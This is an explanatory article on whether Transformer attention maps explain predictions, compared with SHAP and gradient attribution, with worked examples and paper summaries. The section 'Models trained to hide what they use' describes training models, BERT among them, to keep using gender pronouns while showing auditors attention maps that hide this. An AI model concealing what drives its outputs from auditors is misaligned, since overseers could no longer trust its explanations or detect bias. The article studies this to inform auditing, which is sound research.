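# Attention maps, SHAP and the explanation of Transformer predictions

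## Attention weights, feature attribution and faithfulness

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or a patient's hourly readings, by repeatedly updating each position with information from the others. Attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, set how much each position takes from each of the others. The model produces these weights with every prediction, so inspecting them requires no extra computation. People often draw them as a heat map and treat the bright cells as the reasons for the prediction. A doctor who sees that a sepsis predictor put most of its weight on the readings from 3 a.m. will naturally conclude that something at 3 a.m. triggered the alarm.

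Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces the debate to two papers from that year. A second approach, feature attribution, ignores the weights and scores each input by how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP, a family of methods based on game theory, is probably the best known. Some researchers would replace attention maps with these scores, some would correct the maps first, and some would combine the two. Much of the disagreement stems from a few definitions and some fairly simple arithmetic inside the attention layer.

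### What an attention layer computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Their model first turns each element of the sequence into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the element's place in the order. An attention layer then multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. As a rough intuition, the query describes what the position is looking for, the key describes what it has on offer, and the value is the content it hands over. (Only training decides what the matrices really do.)

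To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives one score per pair. The layer divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Scaled scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, for instance, become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These are the attention weights. The layer multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds everything up. For all positions at once:

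$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}\big),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values as rows. For a sequence of $N$ positions, $A$ is an $N \times N$ table called the attention map. Row $i$, column $j$ holds the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and every row sums to 1.

One such computation is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by a further learned matrix. The layer then adds its original input back in through a residual connection, so each position's old vector is also carried forward unchanged. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, with a residual connection of its own. The part of the model that reads the input stacks six of these layers, so a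 single sentence produces 48 attention maps there alone. A single map presented as a Transformer's attention is therefore either one of many or an average.

An attention map therefore shows how one head mixed information at one stage. It leaves out the values, the residual path and everything that happens afterwards. Above the first layer, the vector at position $j$ already contains information from many other positions, so a large weight on position $j$ in layer four isn't a large weight on input $j$. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) build explanations from attention weights in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, but even they acknowledge that the weights "do not directly determine model outputs". Vaswani and colleagues briefly mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention, having noticed heads whose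 patterns seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence. But a head can track syntax in general without its map revealing why the model produced a particular output, which is what the dispute is mostly about.

### A head that reads three measurements

Suppose one attention head in a model that predicts electricity demand attends to three past measurements. Let each value be a single number to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

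| Measurement | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, 0.9. The first measurement got the most attention but adds nothing to the output. Nearly all of the output comes from the second measurement, which got a fifth of the attention, and the third lowers it slightly. A heat map of the weights would show the first cell brightest, and it could not show that the third measurement lowers the output, because softmax weights are never negative.

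A token can receive a large attention weight even if its value vector is small. Attention weights are computed from queries and keys, while value vectors are computed with a separate matrix, and the architecture does not tie the size of one to the size of the other. How often this happens in trained models is an empirical question.

The first measurement adds nothing to the sum, but it still affects the output. Removing it before the softmax raises the other two weights to 2/3 and 1/3 and the output to 3.0. Its presence therefore lowers the output by 2.1, because it takes attention weight that would otherwise go to the other two measurements. The contribution of a measurement must be defined before it can be computed, and explanation methods define it differently.

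### Which variable, and when

The input to a temporal model is usually a grid of variables and time steps. A sepsis predictor might receive 48 hourly readings of each of 20 variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, which makes 960 cells. A useful explanation may have to identify both which variable mattered and at which hour.

For time series, attention maps and attribution scores have different shapes. A preprint of July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, notes that gradient and perturbation methods score every pair of variable and time step, whereas attention weights form a matrix over time steps. If the sepsis model treats each hour as one position, its attention map is a 48 × 48 table with no axis for variables. A bright column at hour 31 shows that other hours gave high weight to hour 31, but not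 whether lactate or heart rate was the reason. Comparing the map with attribution scores requires first collapsing the scores to one per hour. If lactate scored +0.4 and heart rate −0.4 in the same hour, a plain sum would make that hour look unimportant.

An attribution method can score every cell (one variable at one time step) and still get the scores wrong. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated artificial series of 50 variables over 50 time steps, planted a signal in known cells, and trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models to classify the series. They tested a range of gradient and perturbation methods on these models. The methods often found the correct time steps but marked nearly every variable within them as important, including those that carried no signal. SHAP also has trouble with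 patterns that span several variables and hours. Explainers for time series usually score single variables or single steps, which breaks up these patterns, according to *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026).

### Feature attribution

An attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ and gives each input feature a number representing its share of the credit or blame for the output $f(x)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys dozens of such methods. Readers need to know only two families to follow the dispute over attention, one based on gradients and the other on perturbation.

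The gradient of the output with respect to an input is a slope: it measures how fast the output changes when one nudges that input a little. It's cheap to compute, but it can miss an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to start from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and to add up the slopes along the straight line from there to $x$:

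$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in $f$. In general, the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

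Integrated gradients depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input an attribution of 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Sarpong and Commey, who use this example, insist that neither answer is an error, since each baseline corresponds to a different question. An all-black picture is a fairly natural baseline for an image, but it is harder to choose one for clinical series. A blood pressure of zero would indicate that the patient is dead rather than that the reading is missing, and an average blood pressure is itself reassuring information.

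Perturbation methods remove one or more inputs by replacing them with substitutes, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. They don't need gradients, so they work on any model that can be run. But removing inputs one at a time can mislead. If two sensors carry the same signal and the model uses the larger of the two readings, removing either one doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

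Shapley values deal with this by removing inputs in every possible combination. The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In the version for models the players are the inputs. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

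$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the output from adding $i$ to the inputs in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the inputs. So the Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding $i$, taken over all orderings.

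Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the values sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the output with every input present minus the output with none. Symmetry means that two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same value. The dummy property means that an input that never changes the output gets zero. Additivity means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

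Efficiency is the most important property for comparing SHAP values with attention weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it local accuracy. It requires the SHAP values for a prediction to sum to the difference between that prediction and a base value, the average prediction when none of the inputs are known. If a sepsis model's average risk is 0.05 and a patient's is 0.80, the patient's SHAP values must sum to 0.75. They are in units of the output and can be negative. The attention weights in any row of a map sum to 1 whether the predicted risk is 0.80 or 0.02. They are shares of a mixture, so one cannot infer the size or direction of the output from them.

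The efficiency property of Shapley values fixes only the sum of the attributions. Integrated gradients satisfy the same property, yet the two methods can divide an identical total differently. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients can give all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

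Computing $v(S)$ also requires a choice, because most networks cannot run with missing inputs and someone has to decide what replaces them. One can draw replacement values from the data without regard to the inputs that are present, or draw values that are consistent with those inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only if the inputs are independent, and hourly readings from one patient are not. Exact computation takes $2^n$ evaluations and becomes infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so for a grid of 960 cells every practical SHAP method samples subsets of cells or groups cells together, and methods for time series differ in how they do this. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is no "assumption-free" attribution method. That seems right, and it means that one cannot simply treat SHAP values as the ground truth when evaluating attention maps.

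### Faithfulness and plausibility

Either kind of explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, plausibility and utility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the first two, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

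An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Conversely, if a sepsis predictor relies on the fact that somebody ordered a blood test, and hardly at all on the result, a faithful explanation will look absurd to a doctor. That explanation is valuable because it exposes a fault in the model.

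Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. This matters particularly for temporal models, because checking whether a heat map highlights clinically sensible hours is a tempting form of validation that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that attention must be tested even though its weights are a working part of the model, since they treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

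They also recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find some input on which it goes wrong, which makes a verdict of "not faithful" easy to reach. Participants in the attention dispute have not always followed this recommendation.

### Deletion tests

A heat map amounts to a claim that some inputs mattered more than others, and one can test that claim by deleting inputs and running the model again. The two usual scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let $r$ be the set of inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Then

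$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability drops without the top-ranked inputs, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency measures how much it drops with only those inputs, so a small number is good, despite the name. Suppose a model predicts a sepsis risk of 0.80, which falls to 0.35 without the five top-ranked readings and to 0.72 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.08, both of which support the ranking.

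Attention weights and SHAP values are continuous, so researchers have to decide how many inputs count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and average the results. They also score random rankings, because the size of the drops depends heavily on the model.

In the first results, the two standards ranked the methods differently. The models were text classifiers with a single attention layer on top, and the attention weights were compared with plain gradients and LIME, a perturbation method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. On all seven datasets, gradients and LIME both beat the attention weights on comprehensiveness, which reflects how well a method finds the parts of the input that influenced the model. On five of the seven, however, the attention weights agreed best with the passages that human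 annotators had marked as evidence. For film reviews, attention scored 0.129 on comprehensiveness, against 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random rankings, while its agreement with the annotators was 0.417 against LIME's 0.280.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply both scores to temporal models of hospital records. They rank explanation methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so a method ranks high only if it does well on both.

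Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that deleting part of an input may lower a model's score simply because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. In that case, the drop is no evidence that the deleted part mattered. Ismail and colleagues could avoid this problem because they had generated their own data and could refill the deleted cells from the original distribution. Even so, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest had, in most cases, the lowest precision and recall against the planted signal. Some of the low recall may arise because a model needn't use every informative cell, but the low precision is harder to explain this way.

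The July 2026 preprint on time series goes further and calls tests of this kind "necessary but insufficient". Its clearest example has two readings, the second always a fixed multiple of the first: $x_2=\delta x_1$. One forecaster computes $\beta x_2$, and another computes $\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$. The extra term is zero on every series that can occur, so the two always make the same forecast. Kernel SHAP, a version that works on any model, gives the first reading a score of 0.00 under the first forecaster and 0.20 under the second, because it tries pairs of readings that never occur together. A deletion test that replaced only the first reading would also create such a pair, and the resulting change in the second forecaster's output would count as support for the score. The preprint treats the 0.20 as a mistake, but one could equally reply that the second formula does contain $x_1$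 and that SHAP detected it. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation should be faithful to the function the network computes on any input or to its behaviour on the inputs it will actually receive.

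## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

If attention weights were the reasons for a prediction, the inputs with the largest weights should also be the most important by other measures. A very different set of weights should also lead to a different prediction, because otherwise two conflicting heat maps would fit the same output equally well. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation* and found that neither held consistently. Much of the later case against attention maps consists of variations on these tests or attempts to explain their results.

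Both expectations are open to challenge. Using agreement with another measure as a test assumes that the other measure is close to ideal. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) credits this objection to Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among attribution methods themselves. The expectation about different weights assumes that a prediction has only one good explanation, but the lactate and the blood pressure might each have been enough to set off a sepsis alarm. Jain and Wallace concede this possibility, though they would want a heat map to highlight both.

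### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Most of the models in this experiment were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions while keeping a running memory, and none were Transformers. A single attention layer on top gave each word one weight and took the weighted average of the words' vectors, and a final layer made the prediction from that average. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained a much simpler model that processed each word separately, so information from different words was combined only in the weighted average.

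All the tasks used text. Some models classified film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts, news articles or hospital discharge summaries. Others answered questions about CNN articles or short artificial stories (the bAbI tasks), or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Average text length ranged from 8 words in the easiest stories to 2,188 in the discharge summaries of patients with anaemia.

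Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word: the size of the gradient, and the change in the output after deleting that word alone (leave-one-out). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1 and unrelated rankings get about 0. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two scores agree on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

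| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | Averaging model, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts classed as baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Stories needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Film reviews classed as negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Discharge summaries classed as not diabetic | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

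Across all tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging model. Jain and Wallace computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients leave out any influence a word has by shifting attention. Leave-one-out scores include that influence, but they agreed no better with the BiLSTM's attention.

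The low correlations might be due to noise, because a long text contains many words that hardly matter, and τ counts their arbitrary order as heavily as the order of the important ones. Jain and Wallace admit this, but point out that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the sentence-pair task. The averaging model's high correlations are also hard to explain if noise is the cause. Still, the top few words might have matched well even where the full rankings did not, and Jain and Wallace do not settle whether they did.

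They attribute the gap between the two kinds of model to the BiLSTM mixing the words before the attention layer weighs them, so the weight on "waste" applies to a blend of "waste" and its neighbours.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test the other expectation, Jain and Wallace replaced only the attention weights in a trained model and recomputed the prediction. In one version, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For one negative film review, in which the model put most of its attention on "waste", the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median change was also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word had received a large share of the attention.

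They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 0.69. For many texts, the difference came close to that maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

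Diabetes was an exception. When the model classed a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the summary are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so moving attention away from them removes the model's evidence. This suggests that attention maps may be more informative when the evidence is in a few places than when it is spread over the input.

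Shuffling attention weights can have little effect partly because the values they average may be similar. In the electricity example, the three measurements had values of 0, 5 and −1, so the weights mattered a great deal. Had the values been 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, any set of weights would have given an output between 0.9 and 1.1. A recurrent encoder that spreads the same information over many positions tends to make the values similar in this way.

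It is less clear how much the adversarial weights prove. The model never produced them, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that its attention layer might be very unlikely to do so. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, who are themselves sceptical of attention maps, write in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that it is unsurprising for a search through endless possible weights to find some that preserve the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), also objects that the search is too unconstrained.

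### Deleting the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that reach the attention layer, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words of the input. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some attended to every word, while others attended to words within sentences and then to whole sentences.

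Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which gives some support to attention as an explanation. But the effect was often tiny. In 84 to 90 per cent of cases, neither removal changed the decision of the recurrent models that attended to sentences, even though these models typically had ten sentences or fewer to attend to.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and an order based on gradient-weighted attention. The attention order needed fewer removals than the random order, but often more than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder,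 the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Gradient-weighted attention often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

How many words had to be removed to change a model's decision depended heavily on the encoder. Recurrent models that attended to individual words often kept their decision until a large fraction of several hundred words had been removed. Models that blended each word only with its two neighbours on either side changed their decision much sooner, and models without an encoder changed sooner still. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradients did, or better, which matches the high correlations in Jain and Wallace's averaging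 model. Probably the most useful finding in either paper is that attention weights become less informative as the encoder mixes more of the surrounding text into each vector.

The rescaling step affects what this test measures. If $o$ is a head's output, $w_i$ the weight on item $i$ and $v_i$ its value, removing the item and rescaling changes the output by

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(o-v_i)$$

In the electricity example, removing the first measurement raises the output by 2.1, removing the second lowers it by about 1.0, and removing the third raises it by about 0.2. By this standard, the attention weights rank the three measurements correctly. The formula also implies that a heavily attended item can be irrelevant, because removing an item whose value equals the output changes nothing.

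Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention or multi-head attention, the two features that define a Transformer, and they say that these might behave differently. *Contribution Weights* (2026), a more recent paper, tests Transformer language models and reports that attention weights were less reliable than a corrected measure for identifying which tokens could be removed without much harm to a model's performance.

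### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi and colleagues avoided the problem of weights that no model would produce by training models to produce misleading ones. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task, such as "she" and "Mr." for a model that guesses whether a biography describes a surgeon or another kind of physician. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

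$$-\lambda\log(1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the share of attention that goes to the impermissible words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1. It does not discourage the model from using the words, as long as the attention weights on them stay small.

One of the models was BERT, a Transformer. In a task where a person's gender could be identified reliably only with the pronouns, an ordinary BERT gave the pronouns 80.8 per cent of its attention, averaged over heads. With the penalty, that share fell below 0.001 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.9 per cent. A BERT that never saw the pronouns reached 72.8 per cent accuracy, so the penalised model must still have been using them. A variant of the penalty that targets the head that attends most to the pronouns worked about as well,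 so checking the heads one by one would not have helped an auditor.

The trick sometimes failed. One task was to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. When the whole review was impermissible, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that their smaller models lacked the capacity to classify accurately with so little attention on the review. BERT's accuracy did not meaningfully fall.

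They also examined how the models could still use the pronouns while giving them so little attention. After training a BiLSTM to identify gender, they set its remaining attention to the pronouns to zero, and it still classified more than 99 per cent of biographies correctly because the recurrent layer had copied the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model without a recurrent layer dropped to about 50 per cent. It had instead learned larger vectors for the pronouns, so that even a small attention weight multiplied by a large vector affected the prediction.

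Three graduate students then looked at heat maps from models that predicted occupations and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 per cent of predictions when shown the ordinary maps, and for none when shown the manipulated maps. All the models relied on gender and were about 96 per cent accurate. The students rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three people is a very small sample, but a drop from 66 per cent to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

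These results most undermine the use of attention maps in audits, where the developer has a motive to hide something. If a vendor's sepsis predictor gave little attention to a patient's insurance status, a hospital still could not conclude that the predictor doesn't rely on it. The evidence against attention maps is much weaker for models that nobody has tampered with. The ordinary BiLSTM gave about half of its attention to the gender words, and its heat maps led the students to the right suspicion.

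### Why the weights may not be unique

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the input to a Transformer is long, the arithmetic of the attention layer allows very different attention weights to give identical outputs. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if one could work them out from the head's output and the values.

In the electricity example one cannot. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an output of 0.9, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

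$$0.1\times 0+0.3\times 5+0.6\times(-1)=0.9$$

The heat map for the new weights would be brightest at the third measurement instead of the first. The new weights differ from the original ones by −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. These differences sum to 0, so the new weights still sum to 1. The differences also sum to 0 when each is multiplied by its value, so the output stays the same. Adding any fraction of these differences to the original weights produces another set of weights that gives the same output. The weight on the first measurement could be anywhere between 0 and 0.82 with the output still at 0.9, provided the other two weights are adjusted to compensate.

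In general, a head that attends to $N$ positions has $N$ unknown weights. If each value is a list of $d$ numbers, the output gives $d$ equations, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 gives one more. When $N$ is greater than $d+1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so the weights can change in at least $N-d-1$ independent directions without changing the output. The example has three weights and two equations, which leaves one such direction.

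Softmax weights must also be positive, but this constraint rarely prevents a step in any of these directions, because every weight starts above zero and stays there if the step is small enough. Brunner and colleagues note that the room for such steps can disappear when nearly all the attention is on one position.

In BERT, as in the original Transformer, $d$ is 64, so the argument applies to inputs of 66 tokens or more. For a sepsis predictor with heads of that size, it would not apply to 48 hourly readings unless some of the value vectors were linear combinations of others. A week of hourly readings, 168 in total, would leave 103 free directions.

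In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues found a gap in this proof, which doesn't ensure that the head could have computed the alternative weights from queries and keys. Since those vectors have only 64 numbers each, the table of scores that enters the softmax has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 basic rows. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative maps per review. Each map would have needed a score table of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. This doesn't rule out other alternatives that the head could produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard the weights as prone to be non-unique. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) also treats non-uniqueness as a real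 problem for fairly long inputs.

If the weight on a measurement could have been 0.7 or 0.1 with the same result, then a weight of 0.7 cannot by itself show that the output depended heavily on that measurement. The model did compute one particular set of weights, and anyone can look it up. That is a fair point against the claim that the alternative maps describe what happened equally well, but it doesn't justify the usual reading of a heat map, in which a high weight means heavy dependence.

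### Changing the attention of Transformers

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, replaced the learned attention maps of two Transformer forecasting models, PatchTST and iTransformer, with equal weights for all other positions, weights that made each position attend only to itself, or zeros. On most datasets the forecast errors barely changed. In one comparison PatchTST had a mean squared error of 0.277 both with attention and without it. Disturbing a forecaster's attention after training also had little effect, whereas disturbing its feed-forward networks made its forecasts much worse.

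An image classifier with nearly the same architecture as PatchTST behaved quite differently. Its accuracy fell from 89.8 to 33.4 per cent when all its layers used equal attention weights. The finding therefore applies to these forecasters and not to Transformers in general. Still, anyone who wants to explain a forecast with an attention map should first check that the model's accuracy depends on its attention weights.

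Liang and colleagues also trained PatchTST on an artificial series in which the height of each pulse depended on the previous pulse. In the example they show, the model gave almost no attention to the latest pulse and predicted the next one incorrectly. They rightly present this as a failure of the attention mechanism, but the attention map arguably gave a good indication of what had gone wrong.

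*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) makes a similar comparison between attention and behaviour. Santana and Vico gave a model with 4 billion parameters a broken tool and, after repeated failures, sent it one of five messages. A reassuring message raised the share of abandoned tasks from 8 to 36 per cent. The same words in scrambled order drew more attention (0.55 on average, against 0.43) but left the share at 8 per cent. However, Santana and Vico only measured attention, and only in one layer. The scrambled message may have drawn more attention because it was strange, and had no effect because it made no sense.

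In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in every head and layer. The largest constant, 2.0, multiplies such a token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. They expected the extra attention to help the models retain context, because earlier work had suggested that these function tokens anchor it.

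Average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 per cent in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24 per cent in the smaller LLaMA (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive.

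The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The shift was relatively large but tiny in absolute terms, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed it only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for 40 or more. They report the results as changes in "degradation", which they define earlier as the decline of attention with distance, but they never make clear whether the word has that meaning here or refers to worse predictions. Only worse predictions would be a change in behaviour. The intervention also pushed attention towards a whole class of tokens at once, so it did not test whether the tokens a model attends to for a particular prediction are the ones that caused it.

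Dangal and Shakya also cite a retrieval test in which each model had to rank the correct name above three distractors. They argue that the decline of attention with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. That seems right within a single model. OPT and the smaller LLaMA did better when the fact was further away, although changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts. Across models, their results suggest the opposite. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 92 per cent in GPT-2, which succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, by 90 per cent in the smaller LLaMA, which succeeded in 58.5 per cent, and by 82 per cent in OPT, which succeeded in 84 per cent. The models that kept more attention retrieved more facts, although GPT-2 is also about a tenth of the size of the other two.

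## The case that attention can explain a prediction under stated conditions

The evidence against attention maps varies widely between models and tasks. It was much weaker for a diabetes task and for models that did not mix words before weighing them. Several researchers therefore argue that attention weights can explain a prediction under certain conditions, which concern either the task or how developers train the model. A few temporal models have an architecture designed so that people can trace each weight through to the output.

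### An explanation, not the only one

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter reply to Jain and Wallace, who had found very different attention weights that left predictions unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second set of weights does not refute the first. They also think such sets were bound to exist. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier turns the weighted average of 179 vectors into a single score, so a huge number of different sets of weights can produce the same score.

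Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A model learns those parameters together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. Their search shows that the final layer would give the same answer with other weights, but not that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter think a fair test needs a complete adversarial model, one that makes the same predictions as the original but attends to different words across the whole dataset.

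How well this reply succeeds depends on what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist and researchers should ask people to judge them. They accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense if an explanation has to identify what led to the prediction. If a model could produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, its weights would not show how it uses its inputs.

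### Four tests of a model's attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They trained versions that gave every word equal weight and compared F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms. For diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, and for anaemia from 0.938 to 0.899. For AG News, a collection of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and the newsgroup posts from their later tests. Excluding these tasks removes some of the evidence against attention, but it also means users should ignore heat maps on such tasks.

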